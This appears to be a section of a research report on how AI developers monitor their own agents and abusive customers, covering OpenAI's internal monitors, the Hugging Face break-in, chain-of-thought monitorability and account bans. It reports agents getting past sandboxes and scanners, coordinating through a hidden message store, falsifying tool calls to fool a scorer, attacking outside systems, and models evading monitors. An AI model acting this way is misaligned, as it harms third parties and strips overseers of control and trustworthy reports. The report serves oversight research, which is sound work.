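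Magnet, like other monitors, is also weak against an attacker who has a good open model. If the attacker needs the monitored model only for C, the record will contain only one of the three components. Isak and Dressman also point out that an attacker could send each part to whichever model is least likely to refuse it. If those models belong to different companies, each company would hold only part of the record. Giving rare and difficult components more weight would help, but a component with enough weight to trigger an alarm by itself would also flag every legitimate user who needs it.

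Isak and Dressman also left out agents with a memory that lasts between sessions. This memory can help an attacker. Talos found a fraud operator who had stored an instruction to treat all targets as approved in advance, so that it applied to every later session. But memory could also help the provider, who receives anything the agent loads from it as part of the context. The same blanket approval at the start of hundreds of sessions would stand out in a search.

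## OpenAI's monitoring of its own long-running agents

The cases so far began with a person who intended harm, but an agent can also do harm that nobody asked for, for example by getting around a restriction to finish its task. AI developers monitor their own agents for this, and they have some advantages over a provider that monitors customers. They own the machines the agents run on, know which employee started each session, and don't have to protect a customer's privacy when they read the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works out its next step. Even so, OpenAI took a week in July 2026 to discover that its agents had broken into another company.

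### A review within 30 minutes of the session's end

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. The monitor is GPT-5.4 Thinking at its highest reasoning setting, according to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, a survey of published work drafted with help from Claude Opus 4.6. The monitor reads the whole session, including messages, tool calls, responses and the chain of thought, within 30 minutes of the session's end. It sorts suspicious sessions by type and severity and sends them to human reviewers. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) also says the review starts only after a session ends.

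OpenAI monitors more than 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The rest comes mostly from custom or local setups, and the people who build these may also be the ones doing the most unusual work. The figure covers only coding and excludes the agents that OpenAI runs while it trains and tests new models.

Over five months, the monitor checked tens of millions of trajectories. None reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for a model that coherently schemes against its developer. About 1,000 conversations, at most about one in 10,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts. OpenAI's own testers had staged many of these conversations. The most common problems were getting around restrictions, deceiving the user and hiding uncertainty, which together made up less than 1% of traffic. Agents usually did these things to complete the user's task, and OpenAI saw no evidence of other motives.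 In one example, a developer's instructions had encouraged an agent to work around a block. Changing the instructions made the workarounds less frequent but did not eliminate them.

These figures count only what the monitor flagged, and miclchen reports that OpenAI cannot confidently estimate how much the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, but employees mostly notice obvious misbehaviour. It also caught every attempt in a test where an agent tried to sabotage OpenAI's code, but OpenAI considers that test unrealistically easy.

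A GPT-5 model that monitors other GPT-5 models may share their blind spots or even cooperate with them. OpenAI therefore has several monitors, including older models, read each trajectory. Older models are more independent but probably worse at judging what they read. In separate OpenAI research on finding unknown kinds of misbehaviour, GPT-5 did better than o3, while o1, which was about a year old, did worse than both and was not good enough for the task.

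The delay also depends on how long the agent's session lasts. If an agent does something harmful ten minutes into a one-hour session, the review comes at most 80 minutes later. If it does the same thing one hour into a three-day session, the review could come 71.5 hours later. OpenAI planned to add checks that could block high-risk actions before the agent carries them out.

### A restriction that held while models gave up

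OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture about two months earlier. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to it, and it soon behaved in ways that no earlier test had revealed.

In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only on Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's rules required entrants to submit them on GitHub, a public website for code. The model followed the contest's rules. Its sandbox, a closed environment that blocks outside access, should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model got past the restriction and published its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants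 had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7.

Earlier models had given up on the submission when they met the same restriction. The sandbox had therefore seemed secure partly because no model had tried for long enough. As an illustration, suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past a restriction, and attempts are independent:

P(restriction holds) = (1 − 0.01)^n

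If each attempt to get around a restriction has a 1% chance of success, the restriction has a 97% chance of surviving three attempts, a 37% chance of surviving 100, and a 5% chance of surviving 300. A more skilled model would also have a better chance on each attempt. At 2% per attempt, the restriction would have only a 13% chance of surviving 100. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent learns from failures and a well-built restriction may have no flaw to find. But a test with a model that stops after three attempts reveals little about whether the restriction would hold against a model that makes 300.

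Persistence also complicates the earlier argument about counting errors. A more accurate agent makes fewer errors per step, but if it is also persistent, it may be blocked far more times before it succeeds. A monitor watching in real time can treat an hour of blocked attempts as strong evidence that something is wrong.

### Pausing a session while it runs

Many safety controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and requiring the user's approval for sensitive ones. In another case OpenAI describes, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked its first attempt, but the model then got past the scanner through a series of steps. It stated, both to the user and in its chain of thought, that the purpose of these steps was to get past the scanner.

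OpenAI concluded that an agent's steps can each look acceptable while together leading to something nobody would approve. Decomposition attacks also rely on each step looking acceptable. But in this case all the steps were in one session, so a monitor could find the evidence without linking accounts.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that checks the agent's trajectory as it develops for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm is therefore less disruptive than a refusal, although an agent paused on Friday night may sit idle until Monday. To use this design against misuse, a provider would have to send the alerts to its own staff, because an abusive customer would tell the agent to continue.

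Some of the harm came from an ordinary mistake, forgetting instructions. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay within bounds for longer. A more reliable agent should cause less harm through forgetting, even if its persistence causes more harm of other kinds.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. OpenAI did not report counts or a false positive rate. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, and a test on known failures is a poor guide to how well the safeguards would catch unknown ones.

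Two of the missed actions also raise doubts about how OpenAI graded severity. In one, the agent logged in to other machines belonging to its user without a good reason, then tried and failed to reach other employees' machines. In the other, it tried to end every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Both actions might have been more serious if they had fully succeeded, so a grade based on the outcome could underestimate what a more capable agent would do.

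OpenAI restored limited access after these tests. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards, though this finding depends on the new monitor detecting such attempts. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt users less often.

### Alarms before the Hugging Face attack

On the day that post appeared, OpenAI's staff found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without its usual cyber safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Most of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent,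 and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of those were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among these 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

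| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool reports scanning inside the research environment | Staff trace it to ExploitGym and decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of a shared software store | Staff find that agents have taken it over, shut it down and replace it |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
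| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems | Staff investigate and then stop the test |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI links the two incidents and informs Hugging Face |

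OpenAI made the connection nine days after the attack began and seven days after it ended. The agents that set off the alert on 19 July were attacking OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Without that separate attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the report shows that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June and 5 July, the tools worked and people investigated. Staff noticed in June that agents were using the software store to exchange messages, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not recognise how important this was, and a faster monitor would not have corrected that judgment.

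The chain-of-thought monitoring that OpenAI described in March did not help much because it focused on internal coding, while this attack came from a research test. Its 99.9% coverage therefore still left a large gap. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI built the current system after learning what to look for. METR's independent investigation did not assess the safeguards.

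A day's warning would have mattered, because the agents gained administrative access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours after first running a command on one of Hugging Face's servers. Many of the agents ran for days, so a monitor that checked each session only after it ended would have processed much of the evidence too late.

Under its new procedures, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and the most severe alerts reach them at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but they would now need evidence that continuing was safe.

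This rule could take up a lot of staff time and delay research, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 harmless agents, staff would have to review 200 false alarms. At 30 minutes each, the reviews would take 100 hours, and many harmless experiments could stop in the meantime. Staff with that much to review may start to dismiss alarms too quickly.

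The agents also lacked the instructions that OpenAI gives its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, adding the software and standing instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, cut attempts to compromise outside systems by more than 99%. Customers' agents may therefore be much less likely to behave this way, but a developer can't rely on a finished product's protections while still testing the model.

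### What one agent's record could have shown

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought.

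A monitor that read each agent separately could have found many warning signs. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Agents also acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined it anyway. Even a monitor that recognised only one in 100 of these 1,200 agents would almost certainly have flagged at least one if its errors were independent. They would not be fully independent, since nearly all the agents used the same model, but the large number of agents gave a monitor many chances to notice something.

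The size of the operation would have been much harder to see from a single record. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for others to use. Another never touched the compromised servers and only read four files of stolen results that had already been uploaded to a public page. Viewed alone, its record looks like that of an agent downloading public files. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen trajectories, METR could trace the agent's work to the same coordinating agent, which had sent hundreds of assignments.

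A monitor could have linked the sessions through the software store, because the agents left their messages there. Clustering by content, as Brown and colleagues do, might have missed some of these links, since agents with different roles did different work. Monitoring the store would have shown hundreds of supposedly unrelated agents reading and writing the same odd entries. The useful link in this case was a shared service, because every agent belonged to OpenAI and an account or payment card would not have told them apart.

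Isolating agents matters for stopping an attack as well as detecting it, because when agents can leave messages, ending one session does not remove what that agent discovered. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to the store. OpenAI's staff had to disable 311 areas of the store that agents had used for messages and remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

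The record of an agent's actions may also be false. METR found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of them were small and obvious tests, and the preparations for them remained visible. The agents were trying to mislead an automated scorer, and METR saw no reasoning about deceiving people. But OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the monitors use different logs from the transcripts METR received. Either way, monitoring would be safer with a second record of tool calls, kept by a system the agent can't reach.

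METR used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI to analyse the transcripts, or roughly $300 per transcript, including repeated analyses and mistakes. It had to leave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A language model that monitors other agents could easily make the same mistake, particularly if the agent it monitors justifies its actions well.

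### Less evidence in the written reasoning

Much of this evidence was available only because the agents wrote down what they were doing. According to miclchen's summary of OpenAI's research, monitors did significantly better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions. OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their chains of thought, because a model penalised for incriminating text might learn to leave it out.

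This source of evidence has become weaker. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model with a Critical rating for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as how much incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour its chain of thought contains. The Stack quotes the same document as calling the decrease "substantial".

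When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes escaped detection on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests with that instruction, but the system card also reports that monitorability fell on OpenAI's standard tests.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. It infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, because a model that has to work through a hard problem in writing will reveal what it is doing. But a later, more capable model may need only a few lines of reasoning for a task that takes pages today, and its chain of thought would then no longer reveal what it is doing.

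Astra may not be the only model to show this trend. miclchen reports that in an Anthropic test where models have to complete a hidden side task, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the task in its chain of thought 26% of the time, compared with 74% for earlier models. It escaped detection in 18% of attempts when it used extended thinking, and in 46% when its reasoning was fully hidden. Leaving the task out of the reasoning is evidently easier than completing it unnoticed, but the monitor misses many more attempts without the reasoning.

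OpenAI replies that it relies mainly on alignment, meaning training the model not to misbehave, and treats monitoring as an additional layer. It has also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all cases where outside customers use Astra with tools, which takes significant computing power. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

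That result is encouraging, but the number of flags depends on both the model's behaviour and the monitor's recall. For example, if Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitor catches 80, the monitor's recall is 80%. If it flags 40 of Astra's tasks, Astra may have misbehaved in 50 tasks at the same recall, or in 100 tasks at 40% recall. If the monitor in the simulation relied on the chain of thought, lower monitorability could explain some of the improvement. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra, so lower monitorability probably doesn't explain all of it.

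The unnamed critic in *Astra is hard to monitor* thinks that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very likely no longer be able to do the job OpenAI gives it. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more of their work without writing it down. Other experts did not necessarily think this had made Astra itself harder to monitor, but they worried more that other companies would take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

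Without a readable chain of thought, monitors would still have other evidence. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July came from ordinary security and system monitoring, which detected network scans, a failed service and unusual requests. But the alerts did not reveal what the agents were trying to achieve, which may be one reason staff let the test continue in June.

### Four figures that companies could publish

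Recommendations from a fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, call on companies to publish four figures about their monitoring: coverage, detection rate on synthetic attacks, escalation rate and delay. The table compares these figures with what OpenAI has disclosed in the accounts above.

| Figure | What OpenAI has disclosed |
|---|---|
| Coverage: the share of agent activity that the monitor reads | More than 99.9% of internal coding traffic in March; the goal is now every use of a model with tools |
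| Detection rate on synthetic attacks, which testers stage | Every attempt in one easy sabotage test; "considerably more" than before in the replay, without a number |
| Escalation rate: how often the monitor sends a case to people | About 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of trajectories, many of them staged |
| Delay: the time before a review or alert | At most 30 minutes after a session in March; the goal is now 30 minutes after a monitor finds a problem |

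Each figure needs some context to be useful. A company would have to list the kinds of work its coverage figure leaves out, because coverage of coding traffic gave no information about research tests. A perfect detection rate means little if the staged attacks are easy. The escalation rate should come with the share of false alarms and with what people did about the real ones, because the alert of 27 June would have counted as a successful escalation. The delay should be measured from the harmful action, since a target that starts when the monitor detects something excludes the time before detection.

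A company could publish these totals without revealing which behaviour triggers an alarm. It would have to measure them again for each new model, because a detection rate measured on GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, could overstate the rate for Astra, whose chain of thought contains less incriminating information.

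## Account bans and shared intelligence at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI could pause its own agents and search the servers they had used. A provider has less control over an abusive customer, because the attack runs on machines the provider can't reach. The provider can close the customer's accounts, but the same people may continue under new names or with another company's model.

### From a flag to a ban

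Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes six enforcement steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. "Disrupt" means banning the accounts, and "strengthen" means using the findings to improve classifiers and policies. One case in Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026 went through nearly all of them within a month.

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity, and engineer them into live virus. Such research can help vaccine developers, but this project was planned for a military institute. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, so the immediate risk was small, but Anthropic's investigators looked further. They found that the request came from a platform for dozens of life scientists in countries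 where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service that retained no data, and its developers worked through resellers and fake accounts. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected.

The first sign of misuse can also come from outside the company. Anthropic learned of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, which also confirmed who was involved. Anthropic then removed the account and built automated detection based on the account's behavior. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account whose email address had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. A match like this can link an account to an attack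 that the provider never saw.

A company may ban a user for something other than the behaviour that worried its investigators. Two researchers in the September report used Claude to redesign toxins and venoms, work that could lead to painkillers or to incapacitating agents. Anthropic could not establish which they intended, and its classifier let most of the requests through by design. Anthropic banned both users for evading its regional restrictions. A user's location is easier to establish than their purpose, but regional restrictions give no grounds for banning someone who does the same work in a permitted country.

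### One company behind thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually larger, model. Developers often do this with their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when a company secretly collects answers from a competitor's model on an industrial scale. Its September report accuses seven AI developers based in China of new distillation campaigns against Claude since February 2026. Anthropic competes with these developers, and outsiders can't easily check its accusations.

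Anthropic attributes the largest campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The operators added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning, and saved the result as training data for Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 per account.

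Other campaigns were much harder to notice from a single account. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. Many people send more than that by hand, so a per-account limit low enough to stop this would also block ordinary users.

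Anthropic therefore looks for signs in the metadata that accounts belong to the same proxy network, a service that resells access through accounts it controls. The company tries to identify the organisation behind the network instead of banning accounts one by one. This probably removes more accounts at once, although the accounts may keep collecting answers during the investigation.

The collectors also test Anthropic's defences. One developer sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since made the stolen answers less useful by having Claude summarise its reasoning. It also prevents new API accounts from altering the earlier context of a conversation to expose that reasoning. These measures can work even when Anthropic hasn't identified the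 account as fraudulent.

### A year of bans for cyber abuse

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match the activity to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, so the sample was not random. They summarised each account's activity and extracted the techniques from the summary, which gave 13,873 observations.

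Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) had used Claude for activity in ATT&CK's malware development category. The figure counts accounts, not requests for malware or attacks that used it. The category is broader than its name suggests and includes custom scripts, automated account management and ways to avoid browser fingerprinting, which websites use to recognise returning visitors. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from one compromised computer to others on the same network.

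The study gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Requests also shifted from preparation towards work inside a victim's network. Searches for a victim's user accounts rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%.

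Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers were active in each half of the year, and that Anthropic caught 40% of the low-risk ones in both halves. If it caught 20% of the higher-risk ones in the first half and 51% in the second, their share of the bans would rise from 33% to 56% without any change in the attackers. That would be a very large improvement in six months, so better detection probably doesn't explain the whole rise. The shift towards work inside networks also suggests that attackers changed, but that evidence comes from the same banned accounts, so it may partly reflect better detection too.

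A study of banned accounts can't show how much abuse Anthropic missed. A provider that bans 1,000 attackers has caught 80% of all attackers if there were 1,250 and 5% if there were 20,000, but the records of the banned accounts would be the same in both cases. The missed attackers may also behave differently from the banned ones, since those who divide their work well or use each account only once are less likely to leave enough detail to study.

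Outside tips could provide a rough estimate of a provider's recall, the share of abusive accounts its own systems flag. If security companies reported 40 abusive accounts and the provider had already flagged 24 of them, its recall on that group would be 60%. The estimate would be too high if outsiders mostly notice careless attackers, whom the provider also finds easily. But it would give the public some evidence about recall, which a count of bans cannot provide.

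The study also gives a reason to be careful with monitors that count suspicious activities. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across all accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27. Guru and colleagues think GTG-1002 stood out because it used software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence.

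### Few cases on the strongest models

The September report covers misuse that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved the stronger Fable or Mythos models. It was a distillation case, apparently that of Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models.

Restricted access is probably a sufficient explanation for Mythos, which the general public can't use. Fable is generally available, so its safeguards matter more. Zhipu first tried to collect Fable's answers to cybersecurity problems but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, specifically because they considered the safeguards on those models weaker, according to Anthropic. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu did all the work with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5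 because classifiers blocked such requests on stronger models.

In both cases, the safeguards moved the work to other models but did not end it. The bird flu researcher got mostly clerical help from the weaker Claude models, which is a gain for safety, but Zhipu could continue with a leading model from another company. As older and open models improve, attackers who have to switch will lose less.

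Some abuse of Fable may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic selected its most notable cases and did not publish a detection rate for each model. Fable 5 also came out partway through the period, so attackers had less time to misuse it and investigators less time to find them. However, Anthropic keeps data from its most capable models for at least 30 days, which should make abuse there easier to investigate. The two cases in which users switched models are good evidence that the safeguards deter some people, but they don't show how many others got through.

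### Several providers and stolen keys

In October 2026, Business Today reported on an investigation by the security company Straiker into attacks on Latin American banks. The attackers allegedly used models from several providers, including Claude and xAI's Grok, and claimed to be an authorised team testing the banks' security. When the models refused a request, the attackers switched to attack code they already had, so the refusals may not have stopped the attacks.

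Straiker reportedly found a database with thousands of records, including passwords and account details. The widely quoted figure of more than 400 institutions is the number targeted, and nobody has independently verified how many the attackers breached. After Straiker's discovery, Anthropic revoked the compromised credential that gave the attackers access to Claude, and xAI began its own investigation.

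Other attackers have used stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software to a provider. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another case in the September report, a French-speaking activist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with the key owners' requests. It tracked 42 organisations, at least 14 of which were breached.

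Stolen keys undermine attempts to link activity by account. Magnet would add the thief's components to the owner's record, and a ban would cut off the owner, who is also a victim. Revoking the key is fairer, but the thief can still use other stolen keys. A provider could compare a key's current use with its past use. This would easily reveal network scanning on a key that a shop normally uses for its customer service agent, but misuse would be much harder to spot on keys that belong to security companies or busy programming teams.

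When an attack uses several models, providers respond by sharing what they find. The operators of a network of fake dating apps used Claude for the conversations, a second model to suggest replies for paid workers and a third to make profile pictures. Claude could not tell from any single exchange that it was deceiving people for money, and it sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Anthropic banned the accounts and gave the other providers details of how their models had been used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform or one model. According to Business Today, OpenAI told authorities about a Russian and an Iranian influence operation that it had stopped.

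Sharing intelligence helps most when an operation lasts long enough for another provider to act on the warning. Attackers who move between models within an hour will usually finish before the first provider has confirmed its suspicion.

### Back within days

The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access to Claude within days of the bans, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform further. The platform began sending more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic later saw Claude help edit the research results, which showed that the project had continued.

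Alibaba's alleged operators had prepared for a ban. When Anthropic closed their first group of nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved to a second group. The effect of a ban depends on how long an account lasts and how long the attacker needs to replace it:

share of time with access = L / (L + R)

Here L is the average life of an account and R is the time to replace it. If an account lasts 20 days and a new one takes two days to set up, the attacker has access 91% of the time. Banning accounts after two days instead of 20 would cut that share to 50%. But if a replacement is always ready, R is zero, and faster bans only force the attacker to buy more accounts.

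Some attackers replace their accounts before anyone bans them. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used each account for one conversation, asked for one small improvement and then abandoned the account. OpenAI still found the activity and credits its "scaled cyber abuse detection process". All the conversations were about the same program, so a monitor that groups requests by content, like the one by Brown and colleagues, might have linked them even without shared account details.

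Providers try to make new accounts harder to get. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity if it sees signs of resale or of access from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. Criminals already get around such checks on other services. One group in the September report lured people to imitation websites, passed their genuine identity checks on to the real service and took over the verified sessions. VPNs can defeat location checks by hiding where a user is. Fortune (2026) reports that users OpenAI banned in August had used them to get around its restriction on Russia.

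More capable agents could make it easier for banned users to return, because they can register accounts, vary their details and keep track of which ones still work. Attackers' carelessness also helps investigators, such as when they reuse an email address or expose a server. An agent that reliably avoids these mistakes would leave fewer clues, so account linking could become less effective as agents make fewer errors, even though the method doesn't look for errors.

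### Mistaken bans and appeals

Stricter linking and faster bans also affect more innocent users. In October 2026 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a security researcher known as log4j for "Cyber Abuse". According to Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news site, the researcher had published posts about gaining administrator rights on a Samsung television to find out what data it collected. The researcher denies having used OpenAI's models to find or exploit vulnerabilities. By 28 October OpenAI had not confirmed what activity led to it, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban was a mistake.

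In the OpenAI forum post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter of security specialists makes a similar complaint, claiming to have been banned for pasting applicants' CVs into ChatGPT. Such CVs naturally mention hacking tools and attacks. The recruiter appealed, received a standard rejection, and suspects that no person read the appeal. Nobody has verified this claim either. Errors can also affect many users at once. A reply in another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, mentions a mass suspension on 5 July 2026 that OpenAI later reported as resolved.

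Both providers let banned users appeal. OpenAI offers a form and a link in the ban email. Anthropic requires users to log in to the banned account to reach its form, and its Safeguards team can then investigate. Users banned under Anthropic's usage policy can export their data. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledges that misuse can be hard to identify. It places much threat activity in a "gray zone", where a request to translate a text or change some code may be innocent or abusive depending on its context.

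Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to the January edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The campaign group No AI Lockout, citing Anthropic's data, reports that 52,000 appeals were made in that period and 1,700 of them, or about 3.3%, succeeded.

The share of bans that were wrong can't be inferred from the share that were overturned, which was 3.3% of appeals and 0.1% of all bans. Many innocent users may not bother to appeal, operators of thousands of fake accounts have little reason to, and reviewers can reject valid appeals. If 3.3% of all bans were wrong, that would be about 47,000 bans, but nobody knows whether the true number is higher or lower. A provider could find out more by having people thoroughly review a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

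The July edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The total includes violations of regional rules and terms of service, and a single proxy network can account for thousands of bans, so abuse didn't necessarily grow as much. But if the share of mistaken bans stayed the same, the number of people wrongly banned would also have grown nearly eightfold.

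Explaining a ban in detail would help an innocent user correct a mistake, but it would also show an attacker what to change. Providers could reduce this conflict by giving a human reviewer the full evidence and the user only a general reason, such as network scanning or account resale. They could also suspend one capability while they review the case, so that a researcher who loses help with exploits for a week can keep working and doesn't risk losing access to years of unrelated work.

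### A three-hour break-in and a three-day investigation

Suppose that a campaign lasts T days, does harm at a steady rate and ends with a ban after D days. The share of the harm that the ban prevents is

prevented share = 1 − D / T, or zero if D is greater than T

A ban that comes after three days prevents 95% of the harm from a 60-day campaign, 25% from a four-day one, and none from a three-hour break-in. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another group attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, repeating the same method with small changes.

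A late ban can still protect the next victim. An attacker who needs three hours per break-in and works on one target at a time could complete 24 break-ins in three days, and a ban at that point would prevent the 25th. If a better agent needs only one hour, the attacker could complete 72 in the same three days. To keep the number at 24, the provider would have to ban the account within a day, or within 2.4 hours if the attacker ran ten agents in parallel.

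Agents' mistakes have helped limit this speed, but they seem to be becoming less of an obstacle. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point to the bug reports that outsiders send to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In 2025, AI-generated reports of invented flaws overwhelmed projects like curl. By 2026, AI-generated reports were still common, but curl received more reports of confirmed vulnerabilities than it had before AI. They also cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed 32-step simulated break-ins without human help, although only on small, poorly defended networks.

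Bans remain more useful when the harm comes long after the model's work. An influence operation needs time to build an audience, and Anthropic often sees its articles and fake profiles before they are published. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles, but Anthropic closed its account before most of them had attracted many readers. Laboratory research takes months, so a ban can interrupt it too, although the chikungunya case shows how easily a determined group can resume.

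Distillation falls between these cases. At Alibaba's alleged peak rate, each day of delay would have given it nearly 3 million more exchanges with Anthropic's models. A ban can't recover answers that a company has already saved, so stopping a campaign halfway still leaves the company with half the data.

For fast attacks, the provider has to block the harmful action while investigators are still collecting evidence for a ban. Guru and colleagues report that, on its most capable models, Anthropic now blocks requests for activities such as ransomware development and mass data theft as they arrive. It sends some ambiguous security work through a verification programme so that defenders can keep using its models.

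### Detection on networks and at targets

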